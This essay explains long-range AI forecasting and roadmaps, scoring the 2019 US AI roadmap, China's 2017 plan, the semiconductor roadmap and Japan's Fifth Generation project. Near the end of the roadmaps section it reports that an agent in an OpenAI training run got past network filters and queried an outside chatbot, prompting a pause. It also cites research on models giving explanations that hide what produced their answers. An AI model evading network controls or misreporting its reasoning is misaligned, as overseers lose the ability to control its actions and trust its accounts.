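# Forecasting successive generations of AI systems over twenty years

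## What is a generation of AI, and what does it mean to forecast one?

Long-range AI forecasting means assigning dates, or probabilities over a range of dates, to changes in artificial intelligence that are years or decades away. Companies do it when deciding how much to spend on data centres, governments when deciding how soon a law has to be ready, and researchers when choosing a problem that may take them ten years. Much of this forecasting is about when the "next generation" of AI systems will arrive and what it will displace.

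Informed people place that next generation anywhere from about two years away to fifty or more. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, predicted "Nobel-level" research from AI in several fields within two years (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview that AI able to learn as people do was "five to twenty" years off. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he gave no evidence for the range. In Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil gives a median estimate of roughly twenty years until remote work is fully automated. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), gives about a one-in-ten chance that AI able to transform civilisation is more than a hundred years away.

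Some of the gap between these four people's forecasts comes from disagreement about AI. But a good deal of it arises because they are predicting dates for different events and quoting different parts of very wide ranges.

### Networks and architectures

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in numbers that represent a text, a picture or a sound, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for every word that might come next. To train the network, engineers run examples through it, measure how far the output is from the right answer, and use an algorithm to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times, without ever writing down what the network should know. In deep learning, the arithmetic runs through many stacked layers. Vasant Dhar's *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial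 Intelligence* explains that in a vision system, layers near the input tend to respond to lines and colours, and later ones to windows, doors and street signs.

Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run such a network. Engineers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions or multiplications.

An AI system's architecture specifies which numbers feed into which, and in what order. In *AI Architecture*, the economist Robin Hanson lists it as one ingredient of an AI system, alongside hardware, data, parameter settings and hand-made software. He infers its importance from developers' habit of starting over with new architectures instead of building up systems on the old ones.

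A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary forward. When it reaches the 500th word of a document, that summary is its only information about the first 499, and it cannot start on word 500 until it has finished word 499. The best-known version is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter devised some thirty years ago, according to New Electronics' *A Bitter Lesson*.

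The transformer, which eight researchers at Google published in 2017, does away with the running summary. It takes in the whole passage at once and works out, for each word, how much every other word bears on it, an operation called attention. Dhar illustrates this with a chicken that did not cross the road because "it" was wet, or because "it" was tired. The pronoun means the road in the first sentence and the chicken in the second, and only the other words show which. The number of pairs grows with the square of the passage's length, so a thousand words make a million pairs and two thousand make four million. But during training the comparisons don't depend on one another, so graphics chips can do them in parallel. Philipp Dubach's blog essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* says the transformer beat recurrent networks because it suited the hardware in this way, not because it was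 theoretically elegant. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are mostly very large transformers trained to predict the next word of a text.

### What "generation" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a generation is a *model generation*, a developer's next major release, such as GPT-5 after GPT-4. Where one generation ends and the next begins is partly a naming decision, because the developer chooses when a system gets a new number. The new system may have the same underlying design as the last one.

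A *training-method shift* changes how developers train or run a network, but not the kind of network. The recent example is reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which the model writes out long attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists such reasoning methods as landmarks separate from the transformer, along with the earlier use of human feedback that turned language models into chatbots.

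The move from recurrent networks to transformers was an *architectural shift*. The dominant network design changed, but the field kept training neural networks on data much as it had before.

A *paradigm shift* is a more fundamental change. Dhar borrows the term from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, and uses "paradigm" to mean the theories and methods that a research community accepts as its guide. His clearest example is the move from hand-written rules to learning from data. In the older "expert systems", a knowledge engineer questioned a physician and typed in rules, such as one linking unusual pallor to excess bilirubin, and the program chained the rules together. Getting the knowledge out of the experts could take years or even decades, and rules that made sense individually worked badly in combination. In the newer approach, researchers collect the records of people with and without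 pneumonia, for example, and an algorithm finds whatever relationships best predict the disease.

The boundaries are not sharp. Dhar counts large pre-trained models as a separate paradigm shift, although they still rely on deep neural networks, and a stricter reader would classify much of that change as a change in training method. He also uses "generation" for the game-playing search programs of the 1950s and 1960s, for the algorithms that first learned rules from data, and for today's pre-trained models. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, "next-generation AI" means a brain-like design that nobody has built yet. The headline of IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) says that next-generation AI must understand the real world. Its subject, Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had told an audience in Seoul that the next breakthrough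 would come from "world models" (systems that learn to predict the effects of actions in the physical world) rather than from language models.

In Alexander's essay, the choice of what counts as a generation shifts the forecast by seven years. He pictures AI methods as a family tree and asks how far back one must go to find the common ancestor of today's language models and some future AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across cognitive work). He then applies one rule, which extrapolates from the time since the last comparable shift. The rule gives nine more years until an advance as large as the transformer and sixteen until one as large as deep learning.

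AGI, by contrast, is a *capability level*. It describes what a system can do, not how it was built. A later transformer might reach AGI without any new architecture, or a new architecture might replace the transformer because it is cheaper to run, even if it is no more capable. People who doubt that language models can reach AGI link its arrival to the replacement of the transformer, which is one reason the terms get confused. All four estimates at the start of this section are dates for capability levels, not for the end of the transformer.

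Capability levels have fuzzy boundaries too. Ord's essay for Forethought compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for entering the cloud, but once the mist thickens around them, they cannot agree on when they entered it. He thought it was already debatable by early 2026 whether existing systems counted as AGI, and an article in *Nature* argued at the time that they did.

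### What goes into a forecast of a date

A forecast of a date needs a defined event, and Yann LeCun's public statements show why. At Davos in January 2025, he said he expected a new paradigm of AI architectures to emerge within three to five years, between 2028 and 2030, according to AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). In April 2026, Brown University (2026) quoted him as saying that within five years, at the very best, people might be convinced they were on a good path towards human intelligence, but would not have reached it. In an interview covered by the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, he said the need for a paradigm shift would be obvious to everyone by early 2027, though that did not mean anyone would have a solution by then. Someone compiling "LeCun's timeline" could write down 2027, 2030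 or some year after 2031. These dates are compatible because the first is for recognizing a problem, the second is for a new architecture appearing, and the third is for reaching a level of capability.

The word "emerge" is vague, because years can pass between the first paper on a design and when it becomes dominant. A usable definition lets people who disagree now agree later on whether the event happened. For example, the event could be that most of the ten top-ranked language models on a named public leaderboard no longer use transformers at the end of a given year.

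A probability distribution spreads the forecaster's belief over all the possible dates. Here is an invented one for the leaderboard event, as it might look at the end of 2026.

| By the end of | Years away | Chance that the event has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2 | 10% |
| 2030 | 4 | 25% |
| 2036 | 10 | 50% |
| 2051 | 25 | 75% |
| 2076 | 50 | 90% |

The median is 2036, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The quartiles, 2030 and 2051, enclose the middle half of the probability. The 80% interval spans 48 years, from the 10% year, 2028, to the 90% year, 2076. A journalist could therefore truthfully report that, according to this forecaster, the change might come within two years, or that it might not come for fifty. The most likely individual years are 2029 and 2030, but there is still only a 25% chance that the event will have happened by the end of 2030.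 The forecast may have no average date, because part of the last 10% may stand for "never".

The distribution rises steeply at first and has a long tail to the right, and real forecasts tend to share this shape. Ord reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading proponent of early dates, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of March 2026, the distribution peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects that anyone who hears this summarized as "four years" will understand "between three and five". His own median for transformative AI was still 2038 when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in August 2026, and he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

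Ord also suspects that part of the public disagreement is about emphasis. People who worry about early arrival talk about the earliest dates in the distribution because so much would be at stake then, while cautious people talk about the dates that hold most of the probability. He finds that both descriptions fit his own distribution. Someone can also hold a wide distribution without putting numbers on it. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) writes that he would not be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful cognitive work in three to five years, or if in five years they were only better and cheaper in "normal" ways.

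Some forecasts are conditional. Suppose the forecaster in the table thinks there is a 40% chance that progress with transformers will soon stall. If it does, laboratories will search hard for an alternative, and the chance of the event by 2036 is 80%. If it doesn't, the chance is 30%. The overall chance is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50, which is the table's entry for 2036. Quoting the 80% without its condition would overstate how likely the forecaster thinks the event is.

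### Past cases and models of the process

Forecasters can base these percentages on past cases. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened, and the reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. Forecasters call this approach the outside view because it sets aside most of what is special about the case at hand. Forecasters taking the inside view use those particulars to model what drives the process, then run the model forward.

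Hanson takes the outside view, calling past track records the best basis for estimating future progress. He judged that the advances in language models, though exciting, were within the usual variation in the frequency and size of architectural innovations.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AGI safety, takes the inside view in *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that people can found companies and invent sciences without help from a more intelligent species, and that language models cannot do the same. The genome that specifies the human brain is rather small, and evolution changed little of it after our line split from the chimpanzees'. He concludes that a fairly simple learning algorithm with these powers must exist and that somebody will eventually find it. He expects AGI from this new paradigm in "probably 5–25 years", but adds that nobody really knows. His caution is warranted because the argument,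 if sound, shows that such an algorithm exists but gives very little evidence about when it will be found. Byrnes also concedes to the outside view that, where a technology promises extreme profits, sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are rare, though he names a few, including wheels on suitcases.

In the comments on *Foom and Doom 1*, two readers applied the two ways of reasoning to whether a much better paradigm than language models will arrive soon. One granted, for argument's sake, that language models will stall, but saw no compelling reason to expect such a paradigm within five or ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm. The other argued from the price of compute. Something like 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps as much calculation as a human brain does in a lifetime, then cost about $200,000 and should cost about $30,000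 five years later, which would let many more people run experiments at that scale. On these grounds alone, however, the second reader would not put the chance of such a paradigm within ten years above roughly 25%.

The weakest part of the outside view is the choice of reference class. Hanson uses the series of innovations in AI, the sceptical reader uses the study of the brain, and Alexander uses the time since the last shift of similar size. Each choice is defensible, but they lead to different dates, and there is no rule for choosing among them. Conditions may also have changed since the record was made. Alexander expects shifts to arrive sooner than his own rule implies because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. This adjustment adds some inside-view reasoning to an outside-view estimate. Most careful forecasts combine the two views in this way.

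An inside view depends on its model, and a range of dates calculated within that model leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. Another commenter rejected Byrnes's premise about the brain, citing the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's judgement that machine learning researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. If Millidge is right, most of the algorithm that Byrnes considers missing may already be in use.

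## How are long-term AI roadmaps constructed?

A roadmap lays out goals, intermediate milestones and the work needed to reach them. People usually write roadmaps to help bring those goals about, whereas the forecasts above are estimates of when something will happen. Readers easily mistake roadmaps for forecasts because most roadmaps also include dates, and a sentence beginning "By 2040, AI systems will..." could be either a prediction or part of a request for funding.

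### Working backwards from a goal

Roadmap writers usually start with a need that people outside the field would recognize, such as helping elderly people stay in their own homes. They break this down into capabilities. A home-care robot, for example, has to follow slurred speech, remember last week's conversation and notice when something is wrong. For each capability, they set milestones and place them on a timeline. They then list the research problems to be solved between one milestone and the next, along with the people, data, computers and money the research would require. Finally, they circulate a draft, collect objections and revise it. Some groups repeat the process every few years.

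Planners date the milestones in two ways. In backcasting, the planner starts from a desired future state and works backwards to the steps it requires. John Robinson named this method in his 1982 paper on energy policy, *Energy Backcasting*. In extrapolation, the planner measures how fast something has been improving and extends the trend.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a robot misunderstands one remark in 10 in 2020, that families would accept one in 1,000, and that planners want to reach that rate by 2040. Errors must fall by a factor of 100, which takes about 6.6 halvings. If the error rate has been halving every four years, extrapolating that trend suggests that reaching the target would take about 27 years, until 2047. In backcasting, the planners keep the 2040 deadline and calculate that errors must halve about every three years. The milestones are roughly one in 32 by 2025,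 one in 100 by 2030 and one in 316 by 2035. On the existing trend, the robot would still misunderstand about one remark in 320 in 2040, and the planners want funding to close that gap.

The planners chose 2040 as a target based on what they wanted, without calculating how likely they were to meet it. They might privately think there is a 40% chance of getting the funding, a 50% chance of meeting the date if they get it, and a 10% chance if they don't. Their overall chance of meeting the date would then be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26, or about one in four, but the planners would have used the same date if the chance were 5% or 80%. This isn't dishonest, and an ambitious date is useful for working out what has to be ready by 2025. But a reader would be mistaken to treat 2040 as the median of a forecast.

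### The making of the 2019 US roadmap

In 2018 the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American body that promotes computing research, asked Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman to lead work on a twenty-year plan. Gil was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, and Selman was its president-elect. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) set goals for 2040 and recommended what the federal government should fund.

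*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* is based on three two-day workshops, one in November 2018 and two in January 2019. The 91 participants came from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partners. The attendance lists include researchers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but nobody from OpenAI or DeepMind. The participants discussed what society might want from AI, then wrote milestones for five, ten and fifteen years ahead, leading up to "stretch goals" for year twenty.

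Ten days after the last workshop, Gil and Selman presented a preliminary version of the roadmap to a town hall of more than 500 people at AAAI's annual conference. They put a draft summary online for comment in March 2019 and a full draft in May, and released the final version on 6 August. The Computing Community Consortium's *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released* (2019) credits over 100 members of the research community with a year's work.

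All of this revision came before publication. By contrast, the American robotics roadmap, which Gil and Selman cite as a companion to theirs, was first published in 2009 and had a new edition in 2016. A new edition lets authors drop milestones that no longer make sense, whereas comments on a draft mostly catch omissions. In their account of the process, Gil and Selman also don't mention any step where participants estimated how likely a milestone was.

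### One goal, from need to research task

Each workshop produced one research area. *Integrated intelligence* means combining abilities such as language, memory and planning in one system, adapting that system to a particular person or organization, and giving it access to knowledge about the world. *Meaningful interaction* covers conversation, gesture, teamwork and trust. *Self-aware learning* covers systems, including robots, that learn from less data, recognize when they are likely to be wrong and keep working as the world changes.

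For each area the participants wrote short stories about life with the finished technology, 18 in all. One story explicitly uses backcasting. In the spring of 2040 a woman named Sue founds a company to develop an asthma drug, and the story looks back at why this costs so much less than it would have in 2020. Hospitals have standardized their records, the city has sensors throughout, and researchers have used tens of thousands of biological experiments to build simulators of human metabolism. The roadmap then derives research problems from these advances. Linking patients' data to the underlying biology, for instance, requires programs that can learn causes as well as correlations.

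Another story, under health and quality of life, shows the whole path from social need to research task most clearly. Andrei, a four-year-old, sleeps badly and has trouble making friends. Nishi, a household robot, screens him for several conditions using his play and sleep patterns, and finds traits of autism. A specialist then examines him, and Nishi uses therapy games to train his social skills for an hour a day and reports his progress to his parents and doctors.

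The authors conclude that Nishi would have to converse more naturally than the assistants of 2019 and better recognize a child's emotions and motives. In the technical part of the same chapter, under "Enabling Natural Interaction", they describe existing systems as designed for short, transactional exchanges. They want systems that remember earlier conversations, keep a stable personality and start conversations themselves. The table lists the resulting milestones in its first row and includes two other goals for comparison.

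| Capability | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | Stretch goal for 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural conversation | An extended dialogue on one topic | The same, but personalized and using context | Changing topic and returning to earlier dialogues, while keeping track of people's intentions | Extended, meaningful, personalized conversation |
| Self-maintenance | Users make at least 20% of repairs and extensions by interacting with the system | At least 80% | No routine manual checks, with support staff only on request | Years of operation with little or no intervention by designers |
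| Causal knowledge | Elementary school science | High school science in several fields | Several professional fields | Everyday and expert knowledge, usable across many applications |

The roadmap lists research tasks under each milestone. For conversation, these include picking up cues such as gaze and facial expression, modelling what a user wants and expects, and storing the content of past conversations. Researchers would need speech, vision and gesture data from health-care settings, and new ways to protect the privacy of the people recorded. The last part of the roadmap covers institutions, and Gil and Selman propose "AI-ready" homes and hospitals where researchers could collect such data.

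Most of these steps are well argued. Andrei's robot plausibly needs better conversation, and better conversation plausibly needs memory. The order of the milestones is also sensible, since each one more or less contains the one before. The step from milestones to years is weak. The section on natural interaction has no argument for placing personalization five years after extended dialogue rather than two or twelve. Of the document's 37 lists of milestones like the rows in the table, 32 place them at 5, 10 and 15 years, and the other five at 5, 10 and 20. Problems as different as protecting privacy and learning cause and effect are unlikely to advance at the same five-year intervals, so the intervals almost certainly come from the workshops' format.

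Few of the milestones come with a test. The self-maintenance row is one of the easier ones to check, because someone could count repairs and extensions and calculate a percentage. The roadmap doesn't define "extended" for dialogue, and its chapter on learning calls the evaluation of interactive systems an open research question. Chatbots arguably met the five-year conversation milestone by the end of 2022, but the wording makes it hard to be more definite. The deadline for that milestone could be 2024, counting five years from publication, or 2025, counting back from 2040.

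### Conditions, money and architecture

The roadmap's interaction chapter ends by predicting that in 20 years people will see AI that communicates naturally and collaboratively "if research is properly supported", and its recommendations warn that progress will be slow at current funding levels. The milestones therefore depend on somebody accepting the recommendations. The roadmap gives no probability that this will happen, or that the milestones will be met if it does.

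The document contains only one unconditional forecast. Gil and Selman write that in twenty years AI systems "will be far from having general intelligent capabilities". That sentence is better evidence of what these researchers expected in 2019 than all 37 lists of milestones.

The recommendations come in three groups. The largest is a national AI infrastructure with four parts: shared data and software, a series of public research challenges, research centres run jointly by several universities, and laboratories in settings such as hospitals and schools. The second is a training programme for everyone from schoolchildren to doctoral students and workers changing careers. The third is more money for existing grants, so that the new institutions do not crowd out basic research.

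Each research centre would have about 100 faculty members, 200 AI engineers and 500 students. Each laboratory would have about 50 permanent AI researchers, 50 visitors from the centres, 100 to 200 engineers and 100 specialists in fields such as medicine. The roadmap's text specifies decade-long funding for both, but a diagram in the copy from the Computing Research Association, CCC's parent body, gives the funding as "multi-decade". The same diagram compares the laboratories to DeepMind and lists DeepMind's staff as about 400 AI scientists and 600 software developers.

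Most of the people who wrote this plan were professors, and such centres would employ professors. Their grievances were real. Companies held the best data and computers and were hiring away university staff, and grants since the mid-1980s had mostly been short and small. To argue for more funding, Gil and Selman cite the Apollo programme ($144 billion), the Human Genome Project ($2.7 billion) and the AI budgets of Germany, France, Britain and China. The need to win funding probably pulls the plan's dates both earlier and later, because the benefits have to come soon enough for a legislature to care about them, but the work has to last long enough to justify twenty years of support.

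It also affects how the roadmap uses history. The roadmap cites the four decades of research that speech recognition took to mature as a reason for patient funding. As a base rate, the same fact suggests that some of the twenty-year goals will be late.

In principle, the plan leaves room for a new architecture. Gil and Selman call it a key open question whether future systems should be one homogeneous whole, a fixed set of modules, modules that rearrange themselves, or something else. The goals describe what systems should do, so a new design could meet them as written. This is an advantage over Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which committed to a particular kind of machine and fell well short of its aims.

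But the roadmap had to be more specific about milestones and resources. By year five, developers were supposed to build AI systems by combining "off-the-shelf components" for each ability. One of the main resources it proposed was an Open Knowledge Network, a public counterpart to Google's Knowledge Graph. Google's version held about 70 billion explicit statements about a billion things. Both proposals suit a future in which engineers assemble AI from parts and store its knowledge as readable facts. A large language model instead learns many abilities at once and holds most of its knowledge in its weights.

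The chapter on learning, written when the transformer was two years old, describes recurrent networks as the existing way to combine words into sentences and documents. It says attention has "shown promise" and gives predicting traffic jams as the example. I don't think this reflects badly on the authors, because few people in 2019 saw how far the transformer would go. But it does show that leaving the architecture open in the goals is not enough if the budget assumes a particular one.

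### A state plan with dated steps

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, can order the spending that Gil and Selman could only recommend. In July 2017 it issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which has three steps. By 2020 China's AI was to keep pace with the world's most advanced. By 2025 China was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies and applications. By 2030 it was to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation.

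Each step also has a target for the size of the industry. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030, and the target for related industries in 2030 was 10 trillion. The core targets imply growth of about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20% a year from 2025 to 2030, so they look like rounded points on a smooth growth curve.

The target years coincide with the ends of China's five-year plans, which suggests that the administrative calendar influenced them at least as much as any estimate of when breakthroughs would come. Once a target exists, officials have strong reasons to meet it. Ministries and local governments write their own plans to match the national one, subsidize companies and report the results upwards. This makes the industrial targets partly self-fulfilling, but theoretical breakthroughs are much harder to produce on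 instruction. The pressure to meet targets also gives officials a reason to define the "AI industry" broadly.

The State Council hedged against a change of architecture by including several approaches in the plan's research agenda, among them learning from big data, swarm intelligence, systems that combine people and machines, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. The plan's main goals are also relative, such as being "world-leading", so they would still apply if a different architecture became dominant. However, China could miss them through no failure of its own if another country moved faster.

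### A roadmap that helps to make itself true

The semiconductor industry used a roadmap to coordinate thousands of investment decisions. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chip makers, organized the first national edition in 1992. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade, and the roadmap became the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*. Engineers from chip makers, equipment suppliers, universities and government laboratories wrote it to look fifteen years ahead and revised it regularly.

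The semiconductor industry based its roadmaps on Moore's law, the pattern in which the number of components on a chip had doubled roughly every two years for decades. It assumed that the trend would continue and worked out what every part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve in each future year, such as how fine a line the printing machines must draw, how thin the insulating layers must be, and how few defects a wafer could have. The industry therefore used extrapolation to set the goal and backcasting to fill in the steps. The roadmaps' tables were colour-coded, with red marking requirements that nobody knew how to meet in manufacturing, so researchers could see where to look for solutions and everybody else could see where the schedule was in danger.

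Published dates helped the predictions come true by coordinating the chip makers' suppliers. A company that makes the printing machines needs years to develop a new model. If it finishes too early, no chip maker is ready to buy, and if it finishes too late, a competitor gets the order. Firms that supply chemicals, masks and testing equipment have the same problem, and a chip maker can't start production until all of them are ready. If everyone believes everyone else is working to the published date, the suppliers all aim for the same year, and the chip maker can then buy what it needs.

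The semiconductor roadmap's good record in the 1990s is weak evidence that experts can predict technology twenty years out, because part of its accuracy came from coordination. Competition also made its dates too late, which is unusual for a forecast, because each chip maker could see the published schedule and try to beat it. By the late 1990s firms were introducing new generations about every two years instead of every three, and the roadmap had to move its dates earlier.

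The coordination worked because the industry was improving one basic technology, the silicon transistor, on measures everyone accepted. The roadmaps covered possible replacements in a separate chapter on emerging devices, with far less certainty about dates. As shrinking transistors became harder and fewer companies could afford to try, the common schedule lost much of its purpose. The organizers ended the series in 2016, and a successor under the engineering society IEEE now covers a wider range of devices and systems.

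On the hardware side of AI, chip makers, power companies and data-centre builders have to plan around one another, but nobody can schedule the invention of a new learning algorithm for a particular year.

### A laboratory's own targets

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the company's internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail to meet them. This public roadmap has very little detail. It gives a final goal, one milestone 18 months earlier, and the hardware planned for the intern, hundreds of thousands of graphics chips.

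OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI kept the March 2028 target for the automated researcher in the same document.

The evidence for the claim comes from OpenAI's own measurements. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. That may be compatible with the word "intern", since human interns also need plenty of help. But OpenAI also chose the date and defined the event, so outsiders can't easily tell what would have counted as missing the target. A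 fairer test of the 2028 goal would need a definition fixed in advance and applied by someone other than OpenAI.

Altman's dates also show staff which projects will get chips, attract researchers, and reassure investors, who have to pay for computing power long before it earns anything. Those are reasons to choose early dates, but a company that announces a date this close also risks an embarrassing public failure, a risk Gil and Selman did not take with 2040. OpenAI also has far more control over its resources than they had. I'd therefore give its dates more weight as evidence of what the company will attempt, but only somewhat more as evidence of when it will succeed.

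The targets are capability levels, so they do not specify an architecture. An automated researcher might find a replacement for the transformer. OpenAI's very large chip orders, however, favour methods that run well on those chips.

Less than three weeks after the announcement, OpenAI stopped a training run in which an agent had got past network filters and queried an outside chatbot. The company said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that training would resume only when the company was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. An automated researcher would have to be a highly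 capable model that uses tools, so a long pause could delay the 2028 target even if the research proved easy.

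## How have past roadmaps and long-range forecasts turned out?

Nobody can score OpenAI's 2028 target yet, but several older AI plans have reached or passed their dates.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer for AI. The four earlier generations were computers built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The planners wanted machines that could converse, translate between languages and draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. Their preliminary plan called for translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy, leaving people to correct the rest.

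The planners chose logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules, such as "a parent of a parent is a grandparent", and the computer works out what follows from them. Many of these deductions don't depend on one another, so the planners expected hundreds of processors to work on them at once. They aimed for 100 million to a billion logical inferences (roughly, applications of a rule) per second, at least a thousand times what ordinary computers of the time could do.

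By 1992 the project's institute, ICOT, had built several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, and had roughly reached the bottom of that range. It had also produced an operating system, a programming language called KL1, and experimental programs that proved theorems and reasoned about legal cases. The project came close to meeting its main engineering goal, but almost no one bought the machines, and the ministry eventually gave the software away.

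General-purpose hardware had overtaken ICOT's specialized machines. ICOT's engineers needed years to design each specialized processor and made only a few of each. The makers of ordinary microprocessors sold millions, and the revenue paid for a faster design every couple of years. Suppose a specialized machine starts out eight times faster than an ordinary one, and ordinary machines double in speed every 18 months. The lead is gone after three doublings, or four and a half years, about as long as it takes to design the next specialized machine. So in ICOT's follow-on project, engineers wrote a compiler that translated KL1 programs into C, a standard language, so that they could run on ordinary Unix computers.

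The project had also bet on logic programming. Logic programs, like expert systems, needed people to write their rules, and faster hardware could not change that. Systems that learned from data eventually met the project's goals for speech and translation, but only after more than two decades. The planners were right that AI would need massively parallel machines, but the parallel chips it came to depend on were graphics processors, which video-game players had paid for and which multiply large tables of numbers instead of chaining rules together.

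The American government responded to the Japanese plan with its Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. It funded a wider range of chips, computer designs and software, and it too failed to produce machine intelligence. Spreading the money over several architectures was sensible, but most of the AI software it paid for still relied on hand-written rules.

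### Goals that moved with each edition

Revised editions of a roadmap show which goals slipped. A group led by the roboticist Henrik Christensen published *A Roadmap for US Robotics* in 2009 and new editions in 2013, 2016 and 2020. The first edition's manufacturing chapter set goals for 5, 10 and 15 years ahead, or 2014, 2019 and 2024.

The five-year goal was for vehicles to drive in any modern town with clearly lit and marked roads by 2014, about as safely as a person. The goal for 2024 was for them to drive anywhere people can. In 2014, self-driving cars were still test vehicles with someone at the wheel. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. By 2025 it carried passengers in several American cities, but only inside areas it had mapped. The five-year goal therefore took more than ten years, and if "any modern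 town" is read literally, it had still not been met in 2025.

The goals for robot hands were simple grasping by 2014 and, by 2024, a nearly human sense of touch and the ability to manipulate the objects factory workers handle. Simple grasping arrived more or less on time, but robot hands missed the 2024 goal, and factories still employ people for work such as threading cables.

A third goal was to be able to set up a robot assembly line for a new product in under 24 hours by 2014 and in one hour by 2024. Engineers can set up a small, easily programmed arm for a simple job that quickly, but a car maker needs much longer. The goal specified "basic" assembly operations, so whether the robotics industry met it depends on what counts as basic.

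The 2013 edition largely kept these goals but counted their deadlines from the new publication date, so "five years" now meant 2018 and "fifteen years" meant 2028. It did not explain why the work still needed as long as it had four years earlier. Someone who read only that edition would have seen a reasonable schedule and no sign that the first one was already slipping.

### Scoring the 2019 roadmap

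Gil and Selman set their AI milestones at similar intervals, and the first deadlines have arrived. The table gives scores for five of the milestones, counting years from publication in 2019.

| Milestone | Due | Position in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a textbook, work the exercises and prepare new teaching materials | 2034 | Language models do all three, with some errors | About ten years early |
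| Change topic in conversation, return to earlier dialogues and track people's intentions | 2034 | Ordinary chatbots do this, and some keep notes on past conversations | About ten years early |
| Handle unfamiliar objects, including soft ones and liquids, and work safely around people in homes and eldercare | 2029 | Mostly demonstrations and trials | Probably late |
| Give specific reasons for the system's own actions | 2024 | Explanations are fluent but often unreliable | Depends on the reading |
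| Users make at least 20% of repairs and extensions by interacting with the system | 2024 | No published count | Too vague to score |

The workshop participants forecast three steps towards good internal representations, the descriptions a network forms between its raw input and its output. They expected robotics to come first, because they thought researchers would soon know what a robot's representations should look like. They expected conversational agents in ten years and a system that could work through textbooks in fifteen. The actual order was almost the reverse. Language models learned to converse and to work through textbooks within about five years, and robots that learn complex physical tasks from practice are still the least mature of the three.

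Most of the difference probably comes from data. The internet held trillions of words for a language model to learn from, but no comparable record of what a hand feels when it folds a shirt. The participants recognized that such tasks were hard for robots, and wrote that the representations needed to pull a cable through a small hole or mix flour into cake batter were too complex to design by hand. They did not foresee how much a model could learn by predicting text.

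The score for the milestone on explanations depends on how its wording is interpreted. Chatbots readily give reasons for their answers, so a lenient judge would call the goal met. But *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) describes prompts in which the correct answer to every worked example was option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. If an explanation has to identify what produced the answer, developers missed the 2024 date.

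The 20% milestone is hard to check. Users of a modern chatbot change its behaviour by writing instructions, while the developer's engineers train it. Nobody has settled whether an instruction counts as an "extension", or how many instructions equal one training run, so there is no agreed total from which to calculate the percentage.

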